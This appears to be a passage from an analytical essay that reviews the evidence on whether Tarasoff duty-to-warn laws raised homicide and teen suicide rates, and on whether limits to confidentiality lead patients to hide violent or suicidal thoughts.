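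However, the non-stranger figures come from weaker data. Death certificates do not record who the killer was, so Edwards used reports that police agencies send to the FBI voluntarily. These cover about 90% of homicides, and Illinois reported none for parts of the 1980s. He dropped every year in which a state's count was zero, because he couldn't tell whether there had been no killings or no reports. Police may also not know how the killer and victim were related until they solve a case, so a change in how many cases they solve can look like a change in the number of non-stranger homicides.

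The models may also differ. The dissertation's notes list state trends as controls in the estimates for all homicides, but not in those for non-stranger homicides. If Edwards left the trends out, having fewer controls could explain some of the increase from 6% to 13%.

### Which states have a duty

The number of mandatory states depends partly on how one classifies states whose courts, as Johnson and colleagues noted, had only said they would follow *Tarasoff* in the right case. In his dissertation, Edwards put four states in this group: Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina. He counted them as mandatory in his main estimates, but he also split the mandatory states by the source of the duty, counting each duty from the year the state adopted it.

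| Source of the mandatory duty | All homicides | Homicides by people other than strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | 0.100 (0.055) | 0.214 (0.062) |
| Statute | 0.058 (0.028) | 0.124 (0.050) |
| Court had only signalled a duty | −0.027 (0.047) | −0.177 (0.075) |

The last figure in the table, a 16% fall in non-stranger killings after a court hinted at a duty, is more than twice its standard error. That would ordinarily make it statistically significant, although the dissertation does not mark it as such. The fall in those four states more likely had a cause unrelated to the law, whose effect the model couldn't separate from the law's. A hint would be expected to have a weaker effect than a ruling, or none, but not a large effect in the opposite direction.

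If unrelated changes can produce an apparent 16% fall in four states, they could also have affected the results for the other groups. They could account for some of the 24% rise that the model attributes to court rulings, which also depends on a small number of states. On the other hand, the four states pull down Edwards's overall estimate of 5%, so treating Alabama and Georgia as having no duty, as Herbert and Young did, might well make it larger.

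The estimates depend on how the laws are dated as well as how they are categorized. Edwards normally dated a court-made duty from the ruling of the state's highest court, but therapists might react as soon as a lower court rules. When he used the lower-court dates, his first estimate for non-stranger killings fell from 0.123 to 0.076 and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for all homicides rose slightly, to 0.069. The law was also more uncertain than his coding allows for. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* counted 13 states that had not definitively addressed the duty by 2002, whereas Edwards listed seven as having no law.

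Another objection is that a legislature might impose a duty because killings are already rising, in which case the rise would help cause the law. Edwards addressed this by comparing duties imposed by statute with those imposed by courts. Judges deciding a civil suit have less reason to react to crime rates, and he found the word "crime" only four times in all the published opinions. The estimates for court rulings and statutes did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so he inferred that legislatures had not been reacting to crime either. This inference is reasonable, but the standard errors are so large that the test could easily miss a real difference.

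### The crack epidemic

Homicide in the United States rose in the 1980s and fell sharply in the 1990s. Edwards accepts that crack cocaine probably caused many of the killings in inner cities. By his dates, 18 of the 26 new mandatory duties began between 1985 and 1991, in the middle of this rise and fall.

The year effects remove the national rise and fall, but crack reached states in different years and did more damage in some than in others. A state that adopted a duty just as crack arrived would have had more killings for reasons unrelated to therapy. State trends do not solve this problem because a straight line cannot fit a rise followed by a fall.

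Edwards tried to control for crack directly, but no good state-level measure existed. He built an index from drug-related deaths for the years before 1993 and federal cocaine arrests from 1993 on, when arrest data became available. The data source therefore changes around the time the wave peaked. Arrests also depend on where the government sends its agents, so they are an imperfect measure of how much crack a state had.

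Edwards's other checks are more reassuring. He tested for an effect two years before adoption, which should appear if killings were already rising in the states about to adopt a duty, and found nothing significant. He also tested whether the duty appeared to affect car theft, larceny and robbery. Three of the 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance. Crack might be expected to increase robbery as well as murder, so the lack of a clear effect on robbery is some evidence against crack as the explanation.

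Leaving out killings by strangers does not exclude drug-trade killings, however, because rival dealers often know each other. Killings within families would have been a better test. A separate estimate for killings by strangers would also have been a better test, because a duty that depends on an identifiable victim should affect those killings least.

### States that adopted at different times

Economists have also found a problem with this kind of model that few of them recognized when Edwards was writing. When states adopt a law in different years, the model partly compares late adopters with early adopters, as if the law's effects in the early states had stopped changing. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille analyzed this problem in a 2020 article.

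Suppose a duty to warn increases killings by 2% at first and by 10% after several years. A second state adopts the duty while it is still taking effect in the first. Killings then rise by 2% in the second state and by a further 8% in the first. Comparing the two states would suggest that the duty reduced killings in the second by about 6%, although it increased them in both.

Newer methods avoid such comparisons. For example, *Non-Fatal Strangulation Laws and Intimate Partner Homicides* (de Assis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimator that accounts for states adopting the laws at different times.

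The problem could bias Edwards's result in either direction. If the harm from a duty grows over time, 5% is probably too low, and if the harm fades, it is probably too high. Edwards estimated nearly the same effect for the first two years of a mandatory duty (0.053) as for later years (0.056). That suggests little growth or fading, though both estimates come from the same type of model and so may have the same problem. It is also a little surprising that the effect would reach full size so quickly, since patients have to hear about a law before it can lead them to hide anything.

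Nobody appears to have published a replication of either of Edwards's studies. The IDEAS page for his other study, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, lists two citing works, and neither title suggests a replication. A reanalysis would not be especially difficult, because the laws and death counts are public. The hardest part would be agreeing on which states had a duty and when.

### A placebo test with the wrong numbers

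A placebo test looks for an effect where none should exist. Edwards used manslaughter for this test, reasoning that people do not plan it and so would not discuss it with a therapist beforehand. If manslaughter rose along with murder after states adopted a duty to warn, a general increase in violence would be a more likely cause than the duty. Edwards reported that the duty had almost no significant effect on manslaughter.

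The dissertation's main table of manslaughter results does not support that statement. Its coefficients and standard errors are identical to those in the table for all homicides, except that the first coefficient is 0.088 instead of 0.058. The sample size and measures of fit differ, so Edwards probably ran the right regression and pasted in the wrong numbers. If the printed numbers were correct, the placebo test would fail, because 0.088 is almost three times its standard error.

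A second manslaughter table uses the lower-court dates. Its estimates for a mandatory duty are −0.045 and 0.035, neither significant. But the standard errors are 0.079 and 0.098, so the data are compatible with a rise in manslaughter of 5% or even 10%. A test this imprecise could not have detected an effect as large as the one Edwards found for homicide, so passing it does little to support the homicide finding. The journal article's abstract again reports that the findings survive falsification tests.

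The dissertation has other mistakes. It marks the estimate of 0.045, with a standard error of 0.019, as significant at the 0.001 level, but their ratio implies a level of about 0.02. It converts the 5% into 39.3 homicides per state per year, although its own rate of 4.35 per million gives only about 22 in a state of average size. The 39.3 may be left over from the 2010 draft, since it fits that draft's higher estimate. The summary statistics list 47% of governors as independents and 1% as Republicans, so the labels were clearly mixed up. These mistakes don't show that the main estimate is wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to rerun the analysis.

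### Could therapy patients account for a 5% rise?

Most killers are not in treatment, so a duty that applies only to therapists would need a very large effect on a small group to change a state's homicide rate. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. A 5% rise would add five homicides to every 100. If this group committed all five, its total would go from 10 to 15, so the duty would have to make people in contact with services 50% more likely to kill.

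Treatment would also need to have been very effective before the duty. Suppose it had been stopping a third of the patients who would otherwise kill, or five for every 10 who killed anyway. A duty that destroyed the whole benefit of treatment would then add exactly five homicides. If the duty destroyed only half the benefit, treatment would need to have been stopping half of these patients for the increase to be the same. If warnings saved any lives, treatment would need to have been even more effective, because the 5% is the net increase after subtracting those lives.

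In a footnote, Edwards replies that the affected group is probably larger than 10%, because it includes people whom the laws kept out of treatment. This would help if the 10% came from American states with a duty, but it comes from the United Kingdom, whose courts had not adopted *Tarasoff*. People whom such a duty would have scared away could still seek treatment there, and those who went on to kill are already in the 10%. He could argue more persuasively that "recent contact" leaves out people who stopped treatment long before they killed, and that the American share may be higher.

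By contrast, a rough American figure suggests that the group the duty affects is unlikely to be very large. The University of Virginia quotes a statistic that its professor John Monahan often uses: without the crime committed by people with mental illness, the United States would still have 96% of its crime. This doesn't measure the size of the affected group, because it covers all crime rather than homicide, and many people see therapists without having a serious mental illness.

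Cheng and Hoekstra, in *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?*, estimated that homicides rose by about 8% in states that made it easier to use lethal force in self-defense. Those laws apply to everyone, so it would be surprising if a rule about therapists had more than half as large an effect.

A smaller rise is more plausible. A 1% increase would require people in contact with mental health services to commit 10% more homicides, and it is within the range of Edwards's estimates. No increase at all is at the edge of that range. Based on this study, mandatory duties may have increased homicides somewhat, but 5% is probably too high.

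### The rise in teen suicide

Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, reports that teen suicides rose by about 9% in states with duty-to-warn laws, while adult suicides did not rise. If 10 in every 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year, a 9% rise would mean about one more death per 100,000 teenagers each year.

Edwards distinguishes two ways the laws could affect patients. They could directly change how therapists and patients deal with each other, because the therapist might report what the patient reveals. They could also affect patients indirectly by changing mental health services generally. He uses teen suicides to measure the direct effect and adult suicides to measure the indirect one, so his results imply that the laws harmed the relationship between therapist and patient without damaging the wider system.

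It is not obvious why duty-to-warn laws would affect teen suicide, because most of them do not cover a patient who is thinking only of suicide. One possible reason is that teenagers have more to fear from any breach of confidentiality, since a therapist who reports something is likely to involve their parents. Therapists also tend to explain the limits of confidentiality all at once, and a 15-year-old who hears that the therapist sometimes has to tell people may not distinguish between threatening a classmate and being suicidal.

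But therapists could already tell parents about a suicidal child before these laws existed. For this explanation to hold, the duty must have changed teenagers' beliefs about confidentiality much more than it changed the rules that applied to them. It must also have barely affected adults, even though therapists explain confidentiality to them in a similar way. If therapists had become warier of difficult patients in general, suicidal adults should also have had more trouble getting help.

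The lack of an effect among adults therefore counts against a general loss of trust in therapy. Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because many more adults than teenagers die by suicide, which makes the adult rate steadier and a 9% rise easier to detect. Something probably did happen to teenagers in particular in the states that adopted these laws, but the laws may not have caused it. Teen suicide in the United States rose during the 1980s and fell after the early 1990s, so most of the duties began near its peak, as with homicide. States were also raising their drinking ages to 21 in the mid-1980s, which affected almost no one but teenagers. Any estimate for teenagers has to separate the effect of the duty from changes like these.

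The suicide and homicide studies both compare states according to when they adopted the same laws, so the suicide study does not independently confirm the homicide study. If Edwards misjudged which states had a duty, or if the states that adopted one in the late 1980s differed from the rest in some other way, both results could be wrong for the same reason.

### Mental health records and gun sales

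Edwards later co-wrote a study of a different kind of reporting, with nearly the opposite result. Federal law bars people from buying guns if, for example, a court has committed them to a psychiatric hospital. A gun dealer's background check can show this only if the state has sent its records to the national system, and states began doing so at different times. *Slipping Through the Cracks?* (Vars, Meadows and Edwards, 2022) compared changes in suicide and homicide in states that added their records with changes elsewhere.

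Meadows and Edwards found that firearm suicides fell by 3.3% to 4.3% after a state began reporting, and they found no evidence that people used other methods instead. Homicides did not fall. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where both researchers work, put the reduction at roughly 702 suicides a year across 48 states. Firearms account for about half of American suicides, so the reduction is around 2% of all suicides.

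A report to the government about someone's mental health can therefore save lives when it leads to useful action, in this case a blocked gun sale. The finding is consistent with the prediction that patients will keep quiet. Most of the records exist because a court or hospital has already acted, so the patient cannot prevent the report by saying less to a therapist. Some gun owners may still avoid treatment for fear of losing the right to buy guns, but any resulting harm was too small to cancel the benefit.

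Stopping people with serious psychiatric histories from buying guns had no detectable effect on homicide, which also makes it harder to see how a rule about therapists' warnings could have had an effect as large as 5%. The comparison is loose, because the gun rules apply to far fewer people than see a therapist, and buyers a dealer turns away may get a gun elsewhere.

### Concealment or avoidance?

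Even if Edwards's estimates are right, they do not show whether patients concealed violent thoughts or therapists avoided violent patients. Edwards says in a footnote that this question is interesting but "not addressed in this paper." To support the concealment explanation, he cites surveys in which therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to talk. He notes, however, that therapists have a motive to exaggerate the harm from a law that exposes them to lawsuits. He relies on articles about the law and about assessing the risk of violence to support the avoidance explanation.

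He also describes a mixture of the two, in which the therapist invites the patient to conceal something. A therapist could explain the duty so thoroughly at the first session that the patient knows what not to mention, leaving the therapist in "liability-free ignorance". A report can also cause a patient to leave treatment, as may have happened with Poddar.

The suicide study doesn't settle the question either, because its direct effect covers any change in how therapists and patients deal with each other. That would include both teenagers hiding suicidal thoughts and therapists no longer asking about them.

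Statewide death rates are too coarse to separate the explanations, but more detailed records could. If concealment were the main cause, therapists would see about as many high-risk patients as before but hear fewer threats from them. If avoidance were the main cause, people with a history of violence would have more trouble finding a therapist, and more of them would turn up untreated in emergency rooms and jails.

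## What patients disclose when confidentiality has limits

Therapists and patients can report whether patients withheld information in treatment, which statewide death rates cannot show. Researchers have also run experiments in which they promise people different degrees of confidentiality. Most of this evidence suggests that some people hold back when they expect a therapist or doctor to tell someone else. The evidence is much weaker on how many people do so, and weakest on people who intend violence.

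### What therapists noticed

Toni Wise surveyed psychotherapists about a year after the 1976 ruling, and 25% of them had seen patients become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, according to Edwards. In early 1987, Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to about 1,850 psychiatrists and psychologists in California, and 872 returned it (*Warning Third Parties*, 1993). One question was whether patients seemed reluctant to divulge certain information once they learned that the therapist might discuss their case with a third party. Of those who answered, 13% chose "yes", 47% "yes, somewhat" and 40% "no".

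Adding the first two answers gives the 60% that Edwards quotes. This doesn't show that reluctance more than doubled between the two surveys, because Wise's figure concerns violent thoughts, whereas the later question covered any information and any third party, such as an insurer or a relative. Most of the 60% had also noticed only some reluctance.

Therapists had reason to overstate the problem, as Edwards notes, because evidence that the duty harmed treatment might help to overturn it. In the 1987 survey, 49% said they were more afraid of lawsuits since the ruling, although only two of the 872 reported being sued under it. Even a therapist with no such motive may blame the law when a patient goes quiet out of shame. But therapists could also have unknowingly understated the problem, because they would not notice patients who hid their plans well.

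Fewer therapists thought that patients had left because of the duty. About 72% did not believe that any patient had quit after learning that confidentiality had limits. Of the therapists who thought they had lost someone, 50% raised the subject after a threat, about the same share as among all the therapists surveyed. These figures don't support Rosenhan and colleagues' inference that raising it then was the most likely to drive patients away. The 50% appears to be a share of the therapists who lost patients, not the rate of loss among those who raised the subject after a threat, because the percentages for the four possible times add up to 100.

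Many patients had little chance to react to the duty because their therapists hadn't told them about it. Eleven years after the ruling, in the state where the duty began, only 22% of the therapists always mentioned that they might have to break confidentiality, and 12% never did. About a quarter routinely explained it at the start of therapy, and half explained it when a patient had already threatened violence. Unless patients elsewhere learned of the duty from the news or from friends, concealment is unlikely to explain a 5% rise in homicide within two years of a state adopting the duty.

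Therapists had also been breaking confidentiality before any court required it, so patients already faced some risk of exposure. Wise found that half of therapists who treated potentially dangerous patients had warned a victim, the victim's family or the police at least once before *Tarasoff*. In the 1987 survey, 28% said they would warn a potential victim even without a legal obligation, and 69% said it would depend on the circumstances. The ruling probably raised patients' risk of exposure by making warnings more common. Wise found that 17% of therapists had warned a potential victim before the ruling, whereas 39% of those in the later survey had done so since.

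### Experiments with the promise of confidentiality

An experiment can vary what people hear about confidentiality without relying on a therapist's impressions. In a randomized trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues had 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California listen to a recording of a visit to a physician. Some heard the physician promise unconditional confidentiality, some heard a conditional promise, and the rest heard no mention of confidentiality. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that physician.

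Of the students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. The share willing to seek care in future rose more, from 53% to 67%. The difference in disclosure is modest. Its *p*-value of 0.02 comes from a regression, and a simple comparison of the two percentages would not be statistically significant.

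The comparison between the two promises is more relevant to a duty to warn, because a therapist under such a duty cannot honestly promise absolute confidentiality. Of the students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would return to the physician, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one. The trial's abstract does not report a corresponding difference in disclosure. Even the conditional promise had better results than not mentioning confidentiality, so explaining the limits does not necessarily make patients warier than avoiding the subject.

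A fall from 46.5% to 39% means that about one in six of the students who were willing to disclose would stop. In the invented example of 100 patients who intend to kill, the duty caused more deaths than it prevented only if more than a quarter of them hid their intention, so it would still save lives overall if one in six did. But the students were imagining an ordinary medical visit, and hardly any of them can have had a secret as serious as a plan to kill.

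How much patients disclose appears to depend heavily on how much they have to lose. *Confidentiality of Mental Health Information*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1999 report on mental health, summarizes several studies of disclosure. Nowell and Spruill (1993) found that people who were told confidentiality was absolute reported more willingness to disclose than people who were told it was limited. Taube and Elwork (1990) studied actual patients, whereas many other researchers had used students playing patients. They found that disclosure depended largely on how well the patients knew the law on confidentiality and how seriously its limits could affect them.

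Roback and Shelton (1995), also cited in the chapter, noted that some studies had found that believing confidentiality was limited did not deter people from disclosing. But people disclosed less when they faced serious legal or social consequences and knew that certain admissions would trigger a mandatory report.

This could explain why the experiments conflict. An exception for dangerous patients matters little to students who have nothing dangerous to reveal, so an experiment with students may find no effect even if the exception would keep someone with a dangerous plan from disclosing it. An average over all patients would then understate the reaction of the few people the duty is meant to catch. The chapter concludes that strong confidentiality laws are critical to people's willingness to take part in treatment, but its evidence is too weak for so firm a conclusion because most of the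 studies it describes measured attitudes.

Who receives the information also matters. Kremer and Gesten (1998), in *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose*, gave therapy clients and potential clients different descriptions of confidentiality. One set out the standard limits, and another described what therapists typically have to tell managed care companies, which review treatment for insurers. People were less willing to disclose under the managed care conditions. The standard limits normally include an exception for danger, so routine reporting about everyone seems to have put people off more than rare reporting about a few. Kremer and Gesten did not test the danger exception by itself, so their result does not rule out that it also discourages disclosure.

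### Stated willingness and actual behavior

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people said they would do. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure* recorded how much 90 early adolescents actually disclosed. On the 17 most sensitive questions, those assured of confidentiality disclosed the most on average and those who knew their answers would not be confidential disclosed the least, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 30 adolescents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result does suggest that confidentiality does not have a very large effect on disclosure.

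Rosenhan and colleagues found little empirical evidence that patients need confidentiality to speak freely, and cite only one study, on social surveys. In that 1978 study, Eleanor Singer found that promising confidentiality had a small but significant effect on whether people agreed to answer, and saw signs that it improved their answers to sensitive questions. The study measured real behavior, but survey respondents have much less at stake than patients.

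For *Confidentiality*, Appelbaum, Kapen and colleagues (1984) interviewed 58 psychiatric outpatients at a teaching hospital in Pittsburgh. Of those who answered, 57% said that an unauthorized disclosure by their therapist would damage the relationship, but only 10% had ever worried that their therapist might talk to others without permission. Most patients (76%) would react negatively if the therapist told their employer, compared with 43% for a court, 39% for family members and 5% for another therapist consulted about the case.

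Appelbaum and colleagues read the 10% as a sign of trust rather than indifference to confidentiality, since the patients were confident that their therapists would protect their privacy. If they are right, a well-publicized law or a news story that damaged that trust could quickly raise concern, though the interviews don't show whether it would. The interviews also left out people who had already stayed away from the clinic for fear of exposure, and therapists could exclude patients they thought an interview might harm.

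The earlier studies that Appelbaum and colleagues reviewed point in several directions:

| Study | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1963 | 70 psychiatric outpatients | Largely unconcerned that friends, relatives or employers might find out about their treatment |
| Simmons | 46 clients of a university counseling service | Two-thirds willing to have information released without their consent |
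| Lindenthal and Thomas | 76 psychotherapy patients | 22% had held back from seeking therapy for fear of disclosure |
| Lindenthal and Thomas | 76 people who were not patients | 33% said possible disclosure would deter them, at least to some extent |
| Shuman and Weiner | 79 patients of private psychiatrists | 8% would have sought treatment earlier had they known of a law against disclosure |

The 22% figure is the most direct evidence in the table that fear of disclosure changes behavior, but it relies on patients' recollections, and all of these patients eventually entered therapy. Shuman and Weiner also questioned 121 adult education students and found that they would not consider confidentiality when deciding what to tell a therapist unless warned that they might not have it. After such a warning, they expected to disclose much less about sensitive subjects. This is consistent with the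 California survey, in which many therapists avoided giving the warning.

Appelbaum and colleagues also describe a law student's 1962 survey of 108 people, in which 42% said they would be less open with a psychiatrist whom a court might compel to testify. Justice Clark probably relied on this survey in his *Tarasoff* dissent, though he put the figure at five in seven. The student did not choose participants systematically, and answers about court testimony are a poor guide to how people would react to a call to the police.

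The best behavioral evidence in their review comes from a community mental health center that wanted to send patients' information to state agencies. In a sample of 1,620, every patient whom the staff just asked for permission gave it. When the staff told 363 patients that they could refuse, 65% did. Yet the request didn't appear to deter anyone from getting care. People who dislike disclosure may go along with it if nobody tells them they can refuse, and they may protect their information without giving up treatment. Under a mandatory duty, however, patients cannot refuse permission, so they can protect the information only by not mentioning it.

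### How many people hide suicidal thoughts

Researchers know much more about the concealment of suicidal thoughts than of violent ones. Hallford and colleagues combined studies of disclosure, mostly from the United States and Europe, and estimated that fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had told anyone, according to *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*. Disclosure was more common among women and in groups with more psychiatric disorders. It was less common among people who later died by suicide than in community samples, but that comparison is hard to interpret because researchers usually rely on relatives and records to learn what the dead had disclosed, and these sources miss some disclosures. People disclosed more often in writing online than in speech, which is relevant because chatbot users often type.

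Four other studies give a range of figures. For *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,510 American adults online in two samples, one with an average age of 36 and one of people aged 50 and over. *Non-disclosing youth* covers 513 young people with a median age of 17, most of whom had a diagnosed mental disorder. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* uses a general survey of about 14,000 adults. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* covers 100 adolescents in treatment.

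| Study | People with suicidal thoughts | Share who hid them |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, younger sample | Adults who had ever had such thoughts | 38% had avoided telling a clinician |
| Levy and colleagues, older sample | Adults of 50 and over who had ever had such thoughts | 37% had avoided telling a clinician |
| *Non-disclosing youth* | 490 young people | 39% had not told their mental health professional |
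| *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure* | 719 adults with such thoughts in the past year | 48% had not disclosed them |
| *Characteristics of Disclosure* | 76 adolescents in a clinical sample | 16% had told nobody; 9% did not answer |

The lowest rate comes from adolescents already in treatment, who counted as disclosing if they had told even one person, such as a friend. Levy and colleagues' rates include anyone who had ever withheld suicidal thoughts from a clinician, even if they later told that clinician or another. Their survey also didn't distinguish a passing thought from a plan. None of the rates measures how many people hid an intention to act, which is what a reporting duty would target.

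These rates also don't measure harm from duty-to-warn laws, because the studies did not compare places with different rules. A large share of people would hide suicidal thoughts under any law. A reporting duty would do harm by leading some of the half or more who now tell someone to hide their thoughts instead.

### Shame, burden and fear of intervention

Changing the rules on confidentiality will make little difference to people who hide suicidal thoughts out of shame, but a reporting duty could make the problem much worse among those who fear the hospital or the police. Existing surveys only partly separate these motives.

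Levy and colleagues let people choose more than one reason. Their percentages combine the reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse and sexual assault, so the percentages for suicidal thoughts alone may differ.

| Reason for not telling a clinician | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | 73% | 71% |
| Not wanting a judgment or a lecture | 66% | 53% |
| Not wanting a difficult follow-up | 62% | 51% |
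| Not wanting it in the medical record | 57% | 53% |

Embarrassment was the most common reason in both samples, and it would remain even if the clinician could guarantee complete secrecy. But more than half of the time, people also worried about the record, and so about who might see the information later. For suicidal thoughts, the follow-up option gave taking antidepressants and seeing a therapist as examples, so someone who chose it may have wanted to avoid ordinary treatment without fearing coercion. A wish not to burden others was not among the four most common reasons.

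*Non-disclosing youth* suggests a more ordinary reason for not disclosing. Among the young people who had not told their mental health professional, 59% had not made their suicidal thoughts a priority, compared with 26% of those who had told. Some may have wanted to talk about something else, or may have seen their suicidal feelings as a symptom of a problem they were already discussing. Asking such patients directly might help them more than promising secrecy.

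Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked therapy clients to explain in their own words why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Most feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which some expected even if they admitted only mild thoughts. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had attempted suicide soon after reporting no suicidal thoughts at a health care visit. Some had withheld their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of control over what happened next. Others said they had not been having suicidal thoughts when they were asked.

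The difference from Levy and colleagues' results may come from whom the researchers asked and how. Therapy clients have already overcome much of the embarrassment of seeking help, so they might worry more about what the therapist will do. A survey with a fixed list of reasons can also miss a fear that isn't on the list. Embarrassment and fear of the consequences are probably both common, and many people will have both. The evidence on hospitalization is more relevant to a reporting duty, because a police visit is the kind of consequence these clients feared. It also suggests that therapists could reduce this fear while some reporting stays in place, by explaining the rules to clients who wrongly expect to be committed for a passing thought.

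In the survey of California therapists by Rosenhan and colleagues, more had warned the family of a patient at risk of suicide (54%) than had warned the potential victim of a violent patient (39%). About 15% wrongly believed that *Tarasoff* covered suicide threats. If therapists alarmed by *Tarasoff* began telling parents more, that might help explain the rise in teen suicide that Edwards reported. But 71% of the reasons therapists gave for warning families were concern for the patient, and only 14% were fear of liability under *Tarasoff*, so the law can't have been the main reason for these warnings.

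### People who intend violence

None of the experiments described here recruited people who intended to harm someone, and Levy and colleagues did not ask about violent thoughts. Wise's 25% is the only figure specifically about violence, and it comes from therapists. Whether a duty to warn silences violent people more than suicidal ones is therefore mostly a matter of inference.

One argument is that violent patients should react more strongly than suicidal patients to limits on confidentiality. A suicidal patient who speaks up risks a hospital stay and a painful conversation with relatives. A patient who reveals a plan to kill also risks being arrested, losing any guns, and having the intended victim warned and able to take precautions. If people disclose less as the consequences grow, as Roback and Shelton's review and the study by Taube and Elwork suggest, then patients with the most serious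 plans should be the first to withhold them.

Someone determined to kill already has good reason to keep the plan secret, whatever the law requires of therapists. A duty to report can silence only people who would otherwise have talked. They are likely to be ambivalent, frightened by their own thoughts or, like Poddar, in treatment for something else and not careful about what they reveal. Treatment is most likely to stop the ambivalent patients, so if even a few of them stop talking, the result could be killings that treatment would have prevented. Many others who stop mentioning violent thoughts would never have acted on them, so their silence may make their therapy worse but does not add to the number of killings.

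A finding that 25% of therapists noticed reluctance in their patients doesn't show what share of dangerous patients hid their plans. A therapist with one hesitant patient counts the same as a therapist with twenty, and neither can tell which patients would have become violent. No study has measured the share of dangerous patients who hid their plans, which the break-even calculation requires.

The way a therapist gives a warning may affect what the patient says afterward. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* is based on interviews with 46 psychiatric residents in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a *Tarasoff* warning. Johnson and colleagues' review of the evidence on such warnings found that therapists who first discussed the need for a warning with the patient reported a positive effect on the relationship or none, while those who warned without discussing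 it reported harm. Therapists may have chosen to talk first with the calmer patients, who would have taken a warning better anyway, and they were judging the results of their own decisions. Still, the finding fits the case of the 20-year-old who went over the warning letter to his mother with his therapists. A patient who takes part in the warning has less reason to regret speaking openly.

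## Disclosure under other reporting duties and under surveillance

Several reporting laws provide a better test of concealment than the confidentiality experiments, because researchers could track what people disclosed, or whether they sought help at all, after a law took effect. The strongest reaction was at a Maryland clinic for sex offenders, where patients stopped admitting to abuse once psychiatrists had to report it. Elsewhere the reaction was partial, or nobody measured it.

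### The Maryland clinic

Maryland once exempted psychiatrists who treated pedophiles from its child abuse reporting law. The state removed this exemption in two steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. From 1988, therapists had to report adult patients who disclosed child sexual abuse they had committed while in treatment. From 1989, they had to report any abuse a patient disclosed, including abuse before treatment.

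Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues Malin and Dean studied the effect on the university's Sexual Disorders Clinic and published the results in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in April 1991.

| Change in the law | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988: abuse during treatment becomes reportable | Patients disclosing such abuse | 21 a year on average | 0 |
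| 1989: all disclosed abuse becomes reportable | Abusers referring themselves for treatment | About 7 a year (73 in ten years) | 0 |

People already in treatment stopped disclosing after the first change, and people whom the authorities had not caught stopped coming to the clinic after the second. Both are forms of concealment, but a clinic can notice only the first during treatment.

Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of self-referrals after the 1989 law, even though the researchers had little time to observe the law's effect. If self-referrals arrive at random at an average of 7.3 a year, the probability of having none is about 1 in 1,500 for a whole year and about 1 in 40 for six months.

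The study also covered only one clinic and had no comparison group in a state whose law stayed the same. Berlin opposed the laws, and some abusers may have found treatment in another state. The clinicians may also have contributed to patients' silence. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) describes a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who revealed that he had deliberately got around the reporting law. If therapists told patients what to leave out, the fall to zero partly reflects what Edwards called "liability-free ignorance".

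Berlin concluded that the laws led to fewer abused children being identified and fewer offenders getting treatment. The counts fairly directly support the conclusion about children. Patients had been telling the clinic about current abuse about 21 times a year, and the 1988 law was supposed to bring those cases to the authorities. Once patients stopped disclosing abuse, the clinic had nothing to report. Apparently all of them hid it, far more than the quarter at which the duty stopped saving lives in the invented example of 100 patients.

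A duty to report threats would probably not suppress disclosure so completely. These patients had to confess to a serious crime that could send them to prison and cost them their families. Someone who tells a therapist about wanting to kill a coworker has usually not committed a crime yet, and may hope that somebody will intervene. Sex offenders at a specialist clinic also had every reason to know the law, whereas most of the California therapists in the 1987 survey did not routinely explain their state's law to patients.

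Paul Appelbaum, the psychiatrist who had interviewed outpatients in Pittsburgh about confidentiality, drew a similar distinction when the Los Angeles Times asked him about the study. He accepted that therapists should protect a person in danger, but questioned laws that require them to report abuse from years ago when the child is no longer at risk. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught therapists about their duty to report, objected that psychiatrists tend to consider the patient and forget the victim. She proposed keeping the duty but having the authorities give abusers credit for seeking treatment. Patients would then have less to lose by disclosing abuse, but this could encourage them to disclose it only if they heard about the credit and believed they would get it.

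### Confidential treatment in Germany

Germany took the opposite approach to Maryland's. Since 2005, Prevention Project Dunkelfeld has offered confidential treatment to people who are sexually attracted to children and are not under criminal investigation. *Dunkelfeld* means "dark field", a term for crimes missing from official records. Patients can talk about past offenses without legal consequences, according to *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (Beier, Nentzl and colleagues, 2024). The program assessed 1,006 people between April 2005 and December 2016, or about 86 a year.

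The researchers later interviewed 56 men who had completed treatment. Before treatment, 47 of them had committed sexual offenses, but the justice system had known of only 15 of the men. At least 32 had therefore told the program about offenses that the authorities had never connected with them, the kind of disclosure that disappeared in Maryland.

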